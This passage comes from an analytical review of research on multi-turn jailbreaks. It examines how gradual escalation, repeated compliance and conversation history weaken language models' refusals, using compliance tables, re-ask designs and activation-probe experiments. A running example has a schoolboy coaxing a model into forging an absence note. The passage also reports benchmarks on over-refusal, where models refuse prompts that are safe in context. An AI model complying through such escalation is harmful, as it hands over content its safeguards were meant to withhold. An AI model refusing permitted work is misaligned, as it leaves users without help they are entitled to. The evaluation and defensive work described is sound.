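The second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of order. Each conversation ended in one of 50 harmful requests, and the earlier questions came from a collection that labels each question with a level of malice. The experiment compared three schedules with the same number of turns. In the rising schedule, each earlier question was more harmful than the one before. The low-harm repetition schedule reused mild questions throughout. The random-order schedule covered the same range of levels as the rising schedule.

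In the schoolboy's chat, a mild question might be how parents usually word absence notes, and a worse one might be how to describe a headache he doesn't have. Under the rising schedule, he would ask the mild question, then the worse one, and then request the forged note. Under low-harm repetition, he would keep asking about the usual wording. Under random order, he might ask about the headache first.

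| Model | Rising | Low-harm repetition | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Li and colleagues write that the rising schedule had the strongest results on all models, but it tied with low-harm repetition on both Vicuna models and with random order on Mistral. Some of the other gaps are only a few requests out of the 50 in each cell. ChatGLM's 8-point difference between the rising schedule and low-harm repetition is four requests, and Qwen2's gaps are two and three requests.

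Llama-3 is the only model on which the rising schedule has a large advantage over both alternatives, and the size of that advantage is uncertain. In another experiment in the same paper, evenly rising questions led to compliance rates of 68% on Llama-3 and 96% on ChatGLM, compared with 82% and 74% in this one. If the two set-ups were otherwise the same, Llama-3's advantage could be closer to 20 percentage points than 35.

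In all three ties, the tied schedules have the same compliance rate and the same average harm score to two decimals, such as 4.84 for both on Vicuna-7B. Separate sets of conversations would rarely match so closely, so a copying error or shared runs may explain the ties.

Low-harm repetition differs from the rising schedule in content as well as order. It has less harmful material and more repeated text, and its last question is less like the final request. Random order is the better control for content because it keeps the range of harm levels. On Llama-3, random order did no better than low-harm repetition, so harmful questions apparently added nothing when they were out of order, which supports the view that order matters. On Gemma-2-9B, random order came within three requests of the rising schedule and well above low-harm repetition, which suggests that the content of the earlier questions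 mattered more than their order.

The Vicuna results fit neither pattern. These models complied almost every time after mild questions alone, but only about a quarter of the time after a random mixture. Perhaps a harmful question near the start drew a refusal, which then made later refusals more likely. In that case, a gradual rise in harm may have no effect of its own, and the random schedule led to less compliance because of the earlier refusals. Experimenters could test this by scripting the assistant's earlier replies so that every schedule contains the same number of refusals.

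Low-harm repetition may also have had a considerable effect by itself. Li and colleagues list a "relative gain" for each schedule. If this is the final compliance rate minus the starting rate, Llama-3 rose from 0% to 46% without any escalation, which would be more than half of its rise to 82% under the rising schedule. Possible reasons include the extra length, repeated chances to comply, and earlier answers that set a precedent. But this reading of the measure may be wrong, because it gives ChatGLM a starting rate of 0% under two schedules and 40% under the third. For Mistral, it gives a starting rate of 68% under all three, which would mean that most of its compliance had little to do with the conversation.

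### Evidence from newer models

All the models in these two experiments date from 2023 or 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated either comparison on current ones. Zhang and colleagues tested another gradual escalation method on newer models, with a limited number of attempts. It succeeded on 25% of requests with GPT-5 and 73% with Gemini 3 Flash, so the problem persists. But their benchmark compares attacks with each other, so we can't tell from it how the same models would respond to a matched conversation without escalation.

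*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) compares escalating and constant conversations on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Over five turns, the user either progressed from a neutral request to sustained abuse or stayed frustrated without insults. The study measured how the assistants handled abuse, including whether they disengaged, but not whether they granted harmful requests. Each model configuration had 48 escalating conversations but only eight constant ones, and the wording differed in several ways besides the escalation. For these reasons, the paper rules out treating the constant conversations as a causal control.

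*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether a precedent of compliance affects newer models. It reports on 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Established persuasion techniques raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. According to Jordan, the strongest was commitment, a form of foot-in-the-door in which a scripted history shows the model already complying. With it, the share of requests that GPT-5 mini did not refuse rose from 32.7% to 65.8%. Scripting also lets experimenters fix the length and content of the model's earlier replies, which vary freely in both of the *SoK* experiments.

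Extra conversation can also make newer models more cautious. When Jordan had the models answer one harmless factual question on the same topic first, all nine became less willing to give the critical opinion, by 4 to 35 points. One exchange is too short to test the effects of a long context, but the result suggests that a mild earlier question may not be a neutral baseline.

### Length, pressure and recognition

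The number of turns can't explain Llama-3's results in the second experiment. After the same number of turns, covering the same range of harm levels, it granted 82% of requests when harm escalated gradually and 48% when the order was random. Length in tokens could explain that gap only if the random conversations were much shorter than the escalating ones. Early refusals could shorten them somewhat, but probably not by enough, given the small effect of padding on DeepSeek-V3.1. Mistral and Qwen2 complied with at least 90% of requests under every schedule, so their results fit almost any explanation, including length.

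One version of attention dilution is harder to rule out. Under the rising schedule, the question most like the final request comes immediately before it and might compete with it for attention, as similar text did in Liu's lookup task. Equalising the token counts would not remove this effect, because it would depend on similarity and position.

The results also fit both in-context pressure and fading recognition. By the time the schoolboy asks for the forged note, the model has already helped him describe an imaginary headache. That help could serve as a precedent or make the note seem less deceitful. Either effect would make the model comply more often after a rising schedule than after mild questions.

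Random order doesn't separate the two explanations, because opening with the imaginary headache could lower compliance both by drawing an early refusal and by making the boy's wish to deceive the school easier to recognise.

Li and colleagues use both ideas to describe how escalation works. They describe earlier turns changing how the model interprets later ones, which suggests a change in recognition, and a momentum towards compliance, which suggests pressure. Their experiments recorded only whether the model complied, so they can't show whether either idea is right.

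## Re-asking the final request in a fresh context

A fresh-context re-ask sends the final request to the same model in a new chat, which removes the whole history at once. It works with any chatbot and adds only one message per conversation, but the result is clear only if the request makes sense by itself.

Many late requests don't make sense on their own. Suppose the schoolboy never repeats his opening message. After the story about the girl who dodges sports day, he writes, "Now do one like hers, for my swimming on Thursday," and the model writes the forged note. In a new chat, nothing shows what "one" or "hers" refers to. The model will probably reply with a clarifying question, which a judge would count as a refusal if it treats everything short of compliance that way.

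The experimenter could spell out the aim instead: "Forge a note from my mum to get me out of swimming on Thursday." If the model refuses, this doesn't prove that the history had weakened its refusal, because the new message also calls the note a forgery, which the boy never did. The model might have refused the same blunt sentence at turn 30, after the homework, complaints and storytelling.

The verbatim re-ask tests whether the model complies with the same words without the history, while the explicit re-ask tests whether it objects to the boy's aim when he states it openly. A refusal of the explicit re-ask isn't enough to show that the history caused the failure, because that re-ask changes the wording as well as removing the history.

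### Separating the wording from the history

One more condition solves this problem. In a discarded copy of the conversation, the experimenter replaces the boy's last message with the explicit request. With invented compliance rates, the results might look like this:

| Final message | After the history | In a new chat |
|---|---|---|
| "Now do one like hers, for my swimming on Thursday" | 80% | 0% (the model asks what he means) |
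| "Forge a note from my mum to get me out of swimming on Thursday" | *x* | 0% |

The gap of 80 points between the original conversation and the explicit re-ask then splits into an effect of wording and an effect of history:

80 − 0 = (80 − *x*) + (*x* − 0)

If *x* is 75, the model forges the note even when the boy asks bluntly, so the history has weakened its refusal. If *x* is 5, the model still refuses to forge notes at turn 30, and the vague wording accounts for 75 of the 80 points. The history matters in that case too, but mainly because the vague message can't be understood without it.

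Wording can have a very large effect even with no conversation history. Jordan took 265 requests for usable content, such as instructions or text to send, that a model had refused on some attempts and granted on others. A model rewrote each one as a request for an explanation of the same topic. In new chats, the tested models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four attempts. If the rewriting had made no difference, they would have done so for about 29. The reverse change, from a vague question to a blunt demand for something usable, may well be enough to bring back a refusal.

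Li, Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation in which they sent every message as a new conversation. Vague messages also make these results harder to interpret, because a model that can't understand a message may seem to refuse it.

### Writing a final request that stands alone

Experimenters who write their own conversations can avoid the problem by planning the last message first. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), which looks for traces of an unwanted persona in five-turn conversations, uses scripts whose last question should be complete enough to reuse verbatim in a new chat. The script's author writes the follow-up messages before seeing any reply, so can't assume that the assistant agreed to anything earlier. But such scripts leave out conversations in which the user builds on what the model has just written, and those may be the ones most likely to end in a refusal failure.

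Jordan's main experiment applies this principle to refusals. Jordan gave every model the same 60 requests for a critical opinion, each worded identically and sent ten times alone and ten times after one earlier exchange. Jordan had kept only requests that Opus 5 refused at least once in screening, then measured the stand-alone condition again so that chance refusals during screening couldn't lower the baseline.

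Two models with similar baselines reacted in opposite ways to the same kind of history. Opus 5 gave the opinion 29.3% of the time when the request came alone and 65.8% of the time when it had just refused a more extreme version. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Since the final wording was identical, the earlier exchange must have caused both changes. Models also differed with longer histories. *Automating Deception* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2025) reports that including the history raised compliance by up to 33 percentage points on GPT-4o Mini, lowered it by up to 11 on GPT-5 Mini, and changed it by less than 2 on Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

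### One answer read in several contexts

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) is a small Microsoft study of what happens inside the model, and it includes both kinds of re-ask. The team examined two variants of Meta's Llama-3-8B, one with ordinary safety training and one that also had "circuit breakers", extra training that changes the model's internal activations on harmful content so that it can't continue a harmful answer normally. They manually conducted five conversations, each escalating gradually until the model with circuit breakers gave a harmful answer.

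They then kept each final answer fixed and varied the text before it. In every condition, they fed the model that text followed by the same answer, and recorded the activations at each token of the answer. A probe labelled every token as harmful or benign, which gives

harmful share = answer tokens labelled harmful / all answer tokens

The probes were trained on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 benign single exchanges. On held-out data, their accuracy was 0.997 for the original model and 0.999 for the hardened one. Those figures may be too high, because the team seems to have split the data by token, so tokens from one response could be in both the training and the test set. They also don't show that the probes work on longer conversations.

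The table lists the conditions. The last column shows what the hardened model did when it had to write a new answer.

| Text before the answer | Harmful share of the fixed answer | New answers from the hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | Low | Complied in all five (the team chose them for this) |
| Last exchange only | Usually much higher | Not reported |
| Full history as one user message | Almost the same as for the full conversation | Complied in four, refused in one |
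| Full conversation with earlier replies masked | Higher in some conversations, little changed in others | Not reported |
| Explicit aim only | Much higher | Refused in four, wrote gibberish in one |

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested partial histories by keeping only the last *k* exchanges. With *k* = 1, the model gets just the final message and the answer, as in a verbatim re-ask. As *k* grew, the harmful share tended to fall in both models. In every conversation but one, it fell sharply when *k* went from 1 to 2.

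A single extra exchange is much shorter than the tens of thousands of tokens in the padding experiments, so length is unlikely to explain that sharp fall. The content of the added exchange is a more likely explanation, but the team didn't test this by adding an unrelated exchange of the same length. The final message may also make so little sense by itself that the mismatch between it and a long, detailed answer changes the activations.

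Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that no single message contains anything openly harmful, so the model keeps treating the conversation as benign, including the answer that achieves the harmful aim. That would be a form of fading recognition. But a lower harmful share isn't always a mistake. "Please excuse Emma from sports day" is harmless as a line in the boy's story, and a probe that rated it as more benign after a request for a story would be correct. This reasoning applies less well to the five conversations in the study, since most ended in material that is dangerous in any setting.

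### Reading an answer is not deciding to give it

Because the answer is fixed, most of these conditions measure how the model represents text that the experimenter supplies, not what it would have written. The model refuses the explicit aim, so it would rarely produce the compliant answer that the team places after it. Its activations two hundred words into that answer are therefore weak evidence of whether it would have started writing it.

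The harmful share also gives every token equal weight. In a 300-token answer, the first five tokens make up less than 2% of the result, although they often show whether the model is refusing or complying. A signal measured just before the answer begins would be closer to the decision. *ALTSTEER* (2026) measures a signal linked to refusal at that point. The signal was active for 93.0% of harmful requests that came alone and 89.5% of the same requests after one harmless exchange on a related topic. That history was very short and didn't escalate, so the small drop doesn't conflict with the sharp fall that Bullwinkel and colleagues found.

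The few new answers are more relevant to refusal failures, but they come from five conversations with one model, apparently with one answer per condition. If the model complies in four out of five flattened conversations, the 95% confidence interval for its true compliance rate is about 28% to 99%. As described above, its refusals of the explicit aim are also hard to interpret because both the wording and the history had changed.

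The team describes the harmful shares for flattened and ordinary histories as nearly identical. If that also holds for the one flattened conversation that led to a refusal, the probe gave almost the same reading in the format where the model refused as in the format where it complied, so the reading can't be what determined the decision.

Generating several new answers at each value of *k* would make the design much more useful. If the model refuses when given only the last exchange but complies once the experimenter restores the one before it, the restored exchange probably contributed to the failure. An unrelated exchange of equal length would again serve as the control.

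### Do the model's own replies carry special weight?

Flattening a history keeps the words and their order but removes the markers that show who wrote them. In the schoolboy's chat, the model would receive his homework questions, the answers, the story and the final request as one long message from him. If attention dilution causes the failure, the refusal rate should change little, because the text is nearly as long. If the model complies because it has complied before, it should refuse more often, since nothing now marks the earlier excuse note as its own work.

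Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude from the near-identical harmful shares that the models don't give assistant messages more weight than user text with the same content. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) reports average compliance of 37.5% for the bare request, 73.5% for a flattened history and 97.5% for a history with separate turns. In these figures, much of the effect survives flattening, but compliance is 24 points lower than with separate turns.

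As in the shuffling experiments, part of the gap could be a selection effect, because the conversations had already succeeded with separate turns. A fairer test would choose half of the histories because they succeeded with separate turns and half because they succeeded in flattened form, then switch the format of each. If both halves lost about 24 points, the format would have no net effect.

Even a real gap wouldn't prove that authorship matters. A flattened history arrives as a single opening message, the format in which developers mostly test refusals, so the model may be better at refusing in that format. An experimenter could keep all thirty turns but move the text of each reply into the boy's next message and replace the reply itself with "OK". The conversation would still have separate turns and nearly the same words, but the model would no longer seem to have written the excuse note.

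Average success rates can also hide differences between the two formats on individual requests. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), single-prompt versions of attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time and multi-turn versions 24.1%, but often on different items. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only as a single prompt. With GPT-3.5, every attack that worked over several turns also worked as a single prompt, but some worked only as a single prompt.

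Chance alone would produce some of that mismatch. If a model complied half the time in either format, two-thirds of the items that succeeded at all would succeed in only one. Claude 3 Opus's percentages would fit five of twelve items succeeding in one format and one in the other, and six coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. Only repeated runs of each item in both formats, like Jordan's ten per condition, can show which requests depend on the format.

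Masking is a different test because it hides the content of the earlier replies as well as who wrote them. When Bullwinkel and colleagues stopped the final answer from attending to those replies, the share of harmful answers rose in some conversations and barely changed in others. They suspect that the user's messages matter more in the second group. But if the mask blocked only direct attention from the final answer to the replies, information from the replies could still have reached the answer through the user's later messages, which the model had processed with the replies visible. The mask itself may also have distorted the model's processing, as Liu objected about filler text.

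The flattening and masking results are compatible, because the model's earlier replies could make the final answer look benign whether or not they are presented as its own words. On this evidence, the content of those replies matters in at least some conversations. It is still unclear whether authorship adds to that effect, and this can't be determined from harmful shares without new answers.

### A whole aim in one query

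Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) use the explicit form of the re-ask in a much larger comparison. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, they test three models on 132 malicious scenarios from their HarmAmp benchmark. In one condition, a single query states the full objective. In the other, a simulated user pursues the objective step by step, following a plan but adapting each message to the model's replies. The classifier WildGuard labels the responses, and the harm score is the share of conversations with a harmful completion.

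| Model | Full objective in one query | Over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 14.39% |

The number of scenarios rose from 13 to 114 for Llama, from 1 to 56 for Qwen and from 0 to 19 for GPT-5-mini. Extra chances to fail don't seem to fully explain these increases. The plans for malicious scenarios in the full benchmark average 4.2 steps, and 4.2 independent tries at Llama's single-query rate would produce at least one harmful completion in only about 35% of conversations.

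But each step asks for only a piece of the full objective, and the model might have supplied that piece in a new chat too. The schoolboy could ask how parents usually word absence notes, then ask for a polite closing line, and finally ask for the two to be combined with Thursday's date. A model that refuses to forge a note might rightly answer the first two requests in any context. In that case, a higher score over several turns shows that the model didn't connect the pieces, which is a different failure from letting the conversation history weaken its refusal.

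Guo and colleagues attribute the increase to splitting up the objective, and included only objectives that divide naturally into at least three stages. To measure the effect of the history, an experimenter could rewrite each step as a self-contained request and send it alone. If GPT-5-mini still produced harmful completions in about 19 scenarios, the history would have contributed little. If the number fell close to zero, the earlier turns would have led the model to comply with the later steps.

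WildGuard, the judge, missed most unsafe passages in the longer texts that Chen and colleagues gave it. If it read the whole conversation each time here, it may have missed some harmful completions, and the true gap could be larger.

### When the history makes a request safe

Removing the history can also make a harmless request look harmful. Suppose the boy has explained that he is writing a school play and that the forged note is a prop. "Write the note she forges" is then harmless, and refusing it would be overcautious. In a new chat, the model gets the same request without the explanation about the play.

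*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from cases like this, with 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each. Every prompt is safe within its scenario, though often not outside it. The researchers tested four models with and without the context and labelled each reply by hand as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal.

When the models could see the earlier conversation, they became less helpful as it went on. DeepSeek-R1's rate of full compliance fell from 70% to 56%, and Qwen2-VL's from just under 40% to 27%. These figures understate the change because they are running averages over all prompts so far. If the 70% covers the first five prompts and the 56% covers all twenty, DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with only about 51% of the last fifteen. So more history led to more refusals, the opposite of a refusal failure.

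The comparison without context is less clear. Full compliance was generally even lower. Three of the models fully refused about as often or slightly less often, but DeepSeek-Coder refused far more often, with some differences above 40 percentage points. These results don't show that context itself raises refusals, because removing it also removes what made the prompts safe, so some of the refusals without context may have been correct.

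The way Yuan and colleagues supplied the context could also explain why the models refused more as the conversation went on. The models saw the scenario's description only with the first prompt. With each later prompt, they saw at most their four latest replies, so by the sixth prompt their first reply was gone too. They could then pick up the scenario only from replies that still reflected it, and each refusal pushed out a reply that might have. Repeating the description with every prompt would show whether the models refused more because they had lost the scenario or because refusals had built up in the history.

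The same idea improves the re-ask. An experimenter can send the final request in a new chat with only the facts from the history that define it, such as the sentence about the school play, and leave out the insistence and the earlier compliance. The request then keeps its meaning, so a change in the answer is more likely to come from the omitted parts of the conversation.

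## Looking for harm recognition inside the model

Re-asking a request can show that the conversation history changed the answer, but not whether the model still recognised the harm when it complied. With an open model, experimenters can look for that recognition in the activations, but they first have to distinguish it from refusal. A model that refuses to forge a note usually also recognises the deceit, so a probe trained on such cases could be detecting either the recognition or the refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the two in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

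### Two positions and two directions

A token's activations at one layer are several thousand numbers, which define a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is an arrow in this space, and a reading is how far the point lies along the arrow.

Chat models receive each user message inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word to mark the end of the message and the start of the reply. Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last template token. When they deleted the template tokens, Llama-3's refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 96% to 59%, and the other two models' rates fell by 15 and 17 percentage points. Part of the decision to refuse therefore seems to form after the instruction has ended.

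Each direction is a difference between two averages:

harmfulness direction = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless), at the last instruction token

refusal direction = mean(refused) − mean(accepted), at the last template token

In practice, harmful instructions that the model refused supply most of the first average in both lines, so the labels barely separate harm from refusal, and the separation has to come from the token position. Zhao and colleagues checked this with harmful instructions that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had wrongly refused. On average, the accepted harmful instructions looked like other harmful ones at the last instruction token, but like harmless ones at the last template token. The refused harmless instructions showed the opposite pattern.

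This makes it possible to measure how often a model recognises a harmful instruction but does not refuse it. An instruction counts as recognised as harmful if its activations at the first position are closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one. Among the harmful instructions that the models accepted, 94% met this criterion on Llama-2, 59% on Llama-3 and 55% on Qwen2. Among the harmless instructions that they wrongly refused, the figures were 0%, 22% and 8%. So on Llama-3 and Qwen2, a large minority of the accepted harmful instructions did not register as harmful, though some of these may have been mild. The models refused almost everything in two standard datasets, so Zhao and colleagues had to add a broader one, with 44 categories of risk, to find enough harmful instructions that the models would accept.

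### The reply-inversion test

Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. On Llama-3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. Both directions produce refusals, so this test can't show that they represent different things.

The reply-inversion test makes their effects diverge. Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm, to which the model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Recognising harm now calls for an agreeable word instead of a refusing one. For the schoolboy's packing list, the idealised results would be:

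| Steering | Plain request | Request with the harm question |
|---|---|---|
| None | Writes the list | "No" |
| Towards harmfulness | Refuses | "Certainly" |
| Towards refusal | Refuses | "No" |

All three models broadly followed this pattern. With harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction left it at "Certainly".

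This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm. It is less clear that the refusal direction does not. If adding the refusal direction simply makes the model more likely to say "No", the answer would stay "No" whether or not the model now judged the packing list harmful. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless instructions did tend to produce "Certainly", which suggests that it affects the choice of word. Using answer labels unrelated to agreeing or refusing, such as A and B, would show whether the judgement had changed too.

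### Harm readings during multi-turn attacks

Husieva and Alvarez extended the method from single prompts to conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used three published attack methods. Crescendo escalates gradually, ActorAttack approaches its aim indirectly, and X-Teaming plans the conversation first. GPT-4o played the attacker and had at most ten turns per attempt.

The harmfulness directions were computed from 100 harmful aims, each paired with a benign aim on the same topic. One direction came from the aims presented alone, another from the same aims after harmless filler turns, and a third from the last turns of full conversations. The test set contained 50 harmful and 50 benign aims from a different dataset.

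They measure separability by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation has a higher reading than a randomly chosen benign one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Husieva and Alvarez chart the values but describe the trends without giving figures in the text. Separability was weak in early turns and substantially higher in middle and late ones. It was highest when the model could see the whole conversation. Dropping the history or merging it into a single user message generally lowered separability. Directions computed from one attack method worked less well on the others, especially when X-Teaming was involved.

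They conclude that these attacks do not succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm. That may be right, but rising separability is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The rise was clearest for the direction computed from last turns, which should fit late turns best in any case. The attacker's messages also change during the conversation, and Husieva and Alvarez suggest that later ones may state the harmful aim more openly. If the schoolboy moves from asking about absence notes in general to asking for a forged one, the harm reading should rise even if the chat is weakening the model's recognition of harm.

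Diagnosing a refusal failure requires testing the same request at turn 1 and turn 30. Husieva and Alvarez stated the harmful aim on its own after harmless filler, but did not test it that way after an attack. Comparing the model's internal recognition of harm in those two cases would show whether the attack had weakened it.

Differences in topic could also inflate the test results. The benign test aims include roasting a turkey and explaining why Napoleon invaded Russia, and none of the harmful aims cover those topics. Pairing the training aims by topic reduces this problem, but a direction could still separate some test conversations by topic rather than by harm.

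In most settings, harm was more separable than refusal as Husieva and Alvarez measured it. Their refusal direction, which they describe as a proxy, contrasts successful attacks with failed ones, as scored from the final reply. Both groups consist of attacks with harmful aims, so telling them apart is probably much harder than telling an attack from a chat about cooking. Harm could therefore be more separable even if the model represented both properties equally well. Comparing refused turns with answered ones would be fairer.

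The two directions also had low cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones), but this doesn't establish that the model treats harm and refusal as separate concepts. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026), a study of mostly small open models, reports a similarity of about 0.1 and withdraws an earlier claim that refusal depends on a separate feature. The model had refused harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and these prompts had pulled the refusal direction away from the harm direction.

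### Refusal readings over three turns

Li, Zhang and colleagues measured a refusal direction in Llama-3-8B during their own multi-turn attack. At the final layer, the reading was 2.35 for a direct harmful prompt, compared with 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third.

They describe this as a steady decay that builds as the model conditions on its own compliant replies. But 94% of the drop had happened by the first of these readings, when the model had little or no history to condition on. By then the request had softer wording and the model had been given a role, so those changes are the more likely cause. The growing history could explain at most the remaining drop of 0.14.

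The *ALTSTEER* result points the same way, since one harmless exchange before a harmful request hardly reduced how often the refusal signal was active. But *ALTSTEER* counts any signal above zero as active, so it would count readings such as 0.13 and 0.08, and it does not measure the signal's strength.

Li, Zhang and colleagues note that harmless multi-turn conversations, such as technical discussions and creative writing, also naturally have low refusal readings, so a low reading doesn't necessarily indicate a safety failure. At turn 30 of the schoolboy's chat, the reading might be close to zero because most of the chat is about homework and a story. Even if the reading is low because the model is about to comply, it doesn't show whether the model recognised the forgery.

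### Harm signals under other attacks

Some single-prompt attacks also leave harm-related activity in place. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) studied requests that a model refused when asked plainly but granted under attack, 176 on Llama-3-8B and 378 on Llama-2-7B. The attacks suppressed some attention heads, mostly in early layers, but others in the middle layers stayed active. Average activity in the middle layers under attack was 72% of its level when the same requests were asked plainly on Llama-3, and 56% on Llama-2.

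Those averages use absolute values, so a head that an attack pushed strongly in the opposite direction would also count as active. Yin and colleagues also measured activity along the refusal direction, so they can't separate recognising harm from preparing to refuse. Their results show that an attack can succeed without erasing every safety-related signal, but they don't show that the model still recognises the harm.

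Kwon studied an attack that acts only on the start of the model's reply. In four models, harmful requests that the model granted had average probe scores of 0.91 to 0.98, about the same as those it refused. The attack could not have lowered these scores because, as Kwon points out, a model processes text in order, so nothing in the reply can change the activations at the end of the prompt. In a long conversation, the history comes before the request and can change how the model represents it, so the model might no longer recognize a harmful request after thirty turns of chat, even if it does under Kwon's attack.

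### Why the final answer can look more benign

As Bullwinkel and colleagues restored more of the conversation history before a fixed final answer, their probe labelled less of that answer harmful. This looks like the opposite of Husieva and Alvarez's result.

One difference between the two studies is that Husieva and Alvarez took their harm readings at the end of the user's message, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues took theirs from the tokens of the model's answer. Readings within an answer depend heavily on its wording. In Kwon's experiment, the harm reading at the start of a reply to a harmful request was 2.80 normally and 0.22 under the attack. When Kwon made the reply begin by announcing a fun fact, the reading was even lower, at −0.82. The drop under attack was therefore not a clean measure of a change in the decision to refuse.

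That can't explain the trend Bullwinkel and colleagues found, because their answer had the same words in every condition. But the position still affects what the readings mean. The model might represent the boy's message as a request for a deceitful note and "Please excuse him from swimming on Thursday" as ordinary correspondence, in which case both results would be correct.

A second possibility is that the probe's scale shifted. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probes on single exchanges and counted how many tokens fell on the harmful side of a fixed boundary. Husieva and Alvarez measured only whether harmful conversations ranked above benign ones. Suppose three harmful conversations have readings of 3, 2 and −1 at an early turn, and three benign ones have 0, −2 and −3. The harmful conversation ranks higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Later, the harmful conversations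 have readings of −1, −2 and −3, and the benign ones have −5, −6 and −7. The AUROC has risen to 1, but a probe with its boundary at zero has gone from flagging two of the three harmful conversations to flagging none.

Probe scores shift when the input stops resembling the training data. Kwon's probe gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful requests worded like its training examples but 0.49 to unsafe requests from another dataset. Training on a mixture of sources caught more of the unsafe requests but raised the false-alarm rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous from 12% to 64%. *ALTSTEER* reports a similar weakness in Zhao and colleagues' method, which left many harmful prompts from new datasets on the harmless side of its boundary. Since a change of dataset can halve a score, adding a second exchange to the conversation might also lower the score from a probe trained on single exchanges.

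The third possibility is that the conversation's topic and its increasingly explicit messages inflated the late readings in Husieva and Alvarez's study. The rise in those readings would then be weak evidence about harm recognition, and the fall that Bullwinkel and colleagues found could still be real.

A shifted scale seems the simplest explanation because it doesn't require either set of measurements to be wrong. An experimenter could easily test it by placing a harmless answer after benign histories of increasing length and applying the same probe. If the harmless answer's harm score falls as much as the harmful answer's did, the probe's scale has shifted. If only the harmful answer's score falls, the model probably represents that answer as more benign. Probing both the request and the answer in the same conversations would then show whether recognition of the request had faded too.

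### From a readable signal to one the model uses

Even a perfect probe shows only that the activations contain some information. For example, a probe could probably detect from the activations in the schoolboy's chat that the swimming lesson is on a Thursday, but that wouldn't mean the model's refusal depended on the day.

Kwon found some evidence that the strength of the harm signal affects whether the model refuses. With a weakened version of the attack, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and granted the other 29. The harm score before the reply predicted which requests it would refuse, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 depending on the layer. Prompt length and the number of alarming words predicted refusals no better than chance. However, the sample is small, and the requests differed in topic and severity.

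To find out whether the model uses the signal, an experimenter has to change it. Simply adding a large amount of harmfulness at turn 30 would prove little, since that made Llama-3 refuse harmless instructions as well. A more informative patch would restore the reading to what it was at turn 1. If *h* is the activation at the end of the request at turn 30, *v* is the harmfulness direction scaled to length 1, and *a*₁ and *a*₃₀ are the readings at the two turns, the patched activation is

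*h*′ = *h* + (*a*₁ − *a*₃₀)*v*

If the reading has dropped from 4 to 1, the patch adds 3 units along the harmfulness direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the refusal returns, the loss of recognition probably contributed to the failure, but if the model still writes the note, the drop may have been a by-product of something else. If the reading never dropped, the failure more likely occurs between recognising the harm and refusing. The experimenter could then patch the refusal reading at the last template token in the same way.

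The reverse patch would lower the harm signal at turn 1 to its turn-30 level. If the model then wrote the note in a new chat, that result would show that losing that much of the signal is enough to cause compliance. Nobody appears to have tried either patch on long conversations, and Husieva and Alvarez leave steering and patching to future work.

Kwon's interventions show why such tests need controls. Under the attack, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model refused at most 7% of harmful requests. Adding the harmfulness direction during the reply raised the refusal rate to 48%, while random directions of the same size raised it to 14% on average. But individual random directions gave rates from 0% to 60%, so any one of them alone would have been a poor control.

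Replacing the whole activation at the start of the reply restored refusal in every case, whether the replacement was the average from harmful requests or from benign ones, so the disruption itself was enough. A more specific patch added the average difference between the model's state when it refused and its state under attack. This restored 74% of refusals on new requests, compared with none for a random change of the same size, and raised refusals of benign requests only from 12% to 18%. The refusing state can therefore override the attack, but this test doesn't isolate harm recognition, because that state contains much more than the harm signal.

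It also matters where the direction is added. When Kwon added the harmfulness direction at every position instead of only during the reply, refusals of benign requests rose to 40%, presumably because the benign prompts registered as harmful. In the schoolboy's case, the same patch should therefore still leave the model willing to write an ordinary thank-you letter.

### Controls for a probe experiment

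Readings from harmful conversations are hard to interpret without readings from benign ones of the same length. The benign conversations should also resemble the harmful ones. A chat about turkeys is a poor match for one about forged notes, whereas a chat in which the boy's mother has asked him to type a letter to the school would share most of the vocabulary. Ending both kinds of history with the same pair of requests makes it possible to calculate the harm gap:

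gap = reading for the forged note − reading for the thank-you letter

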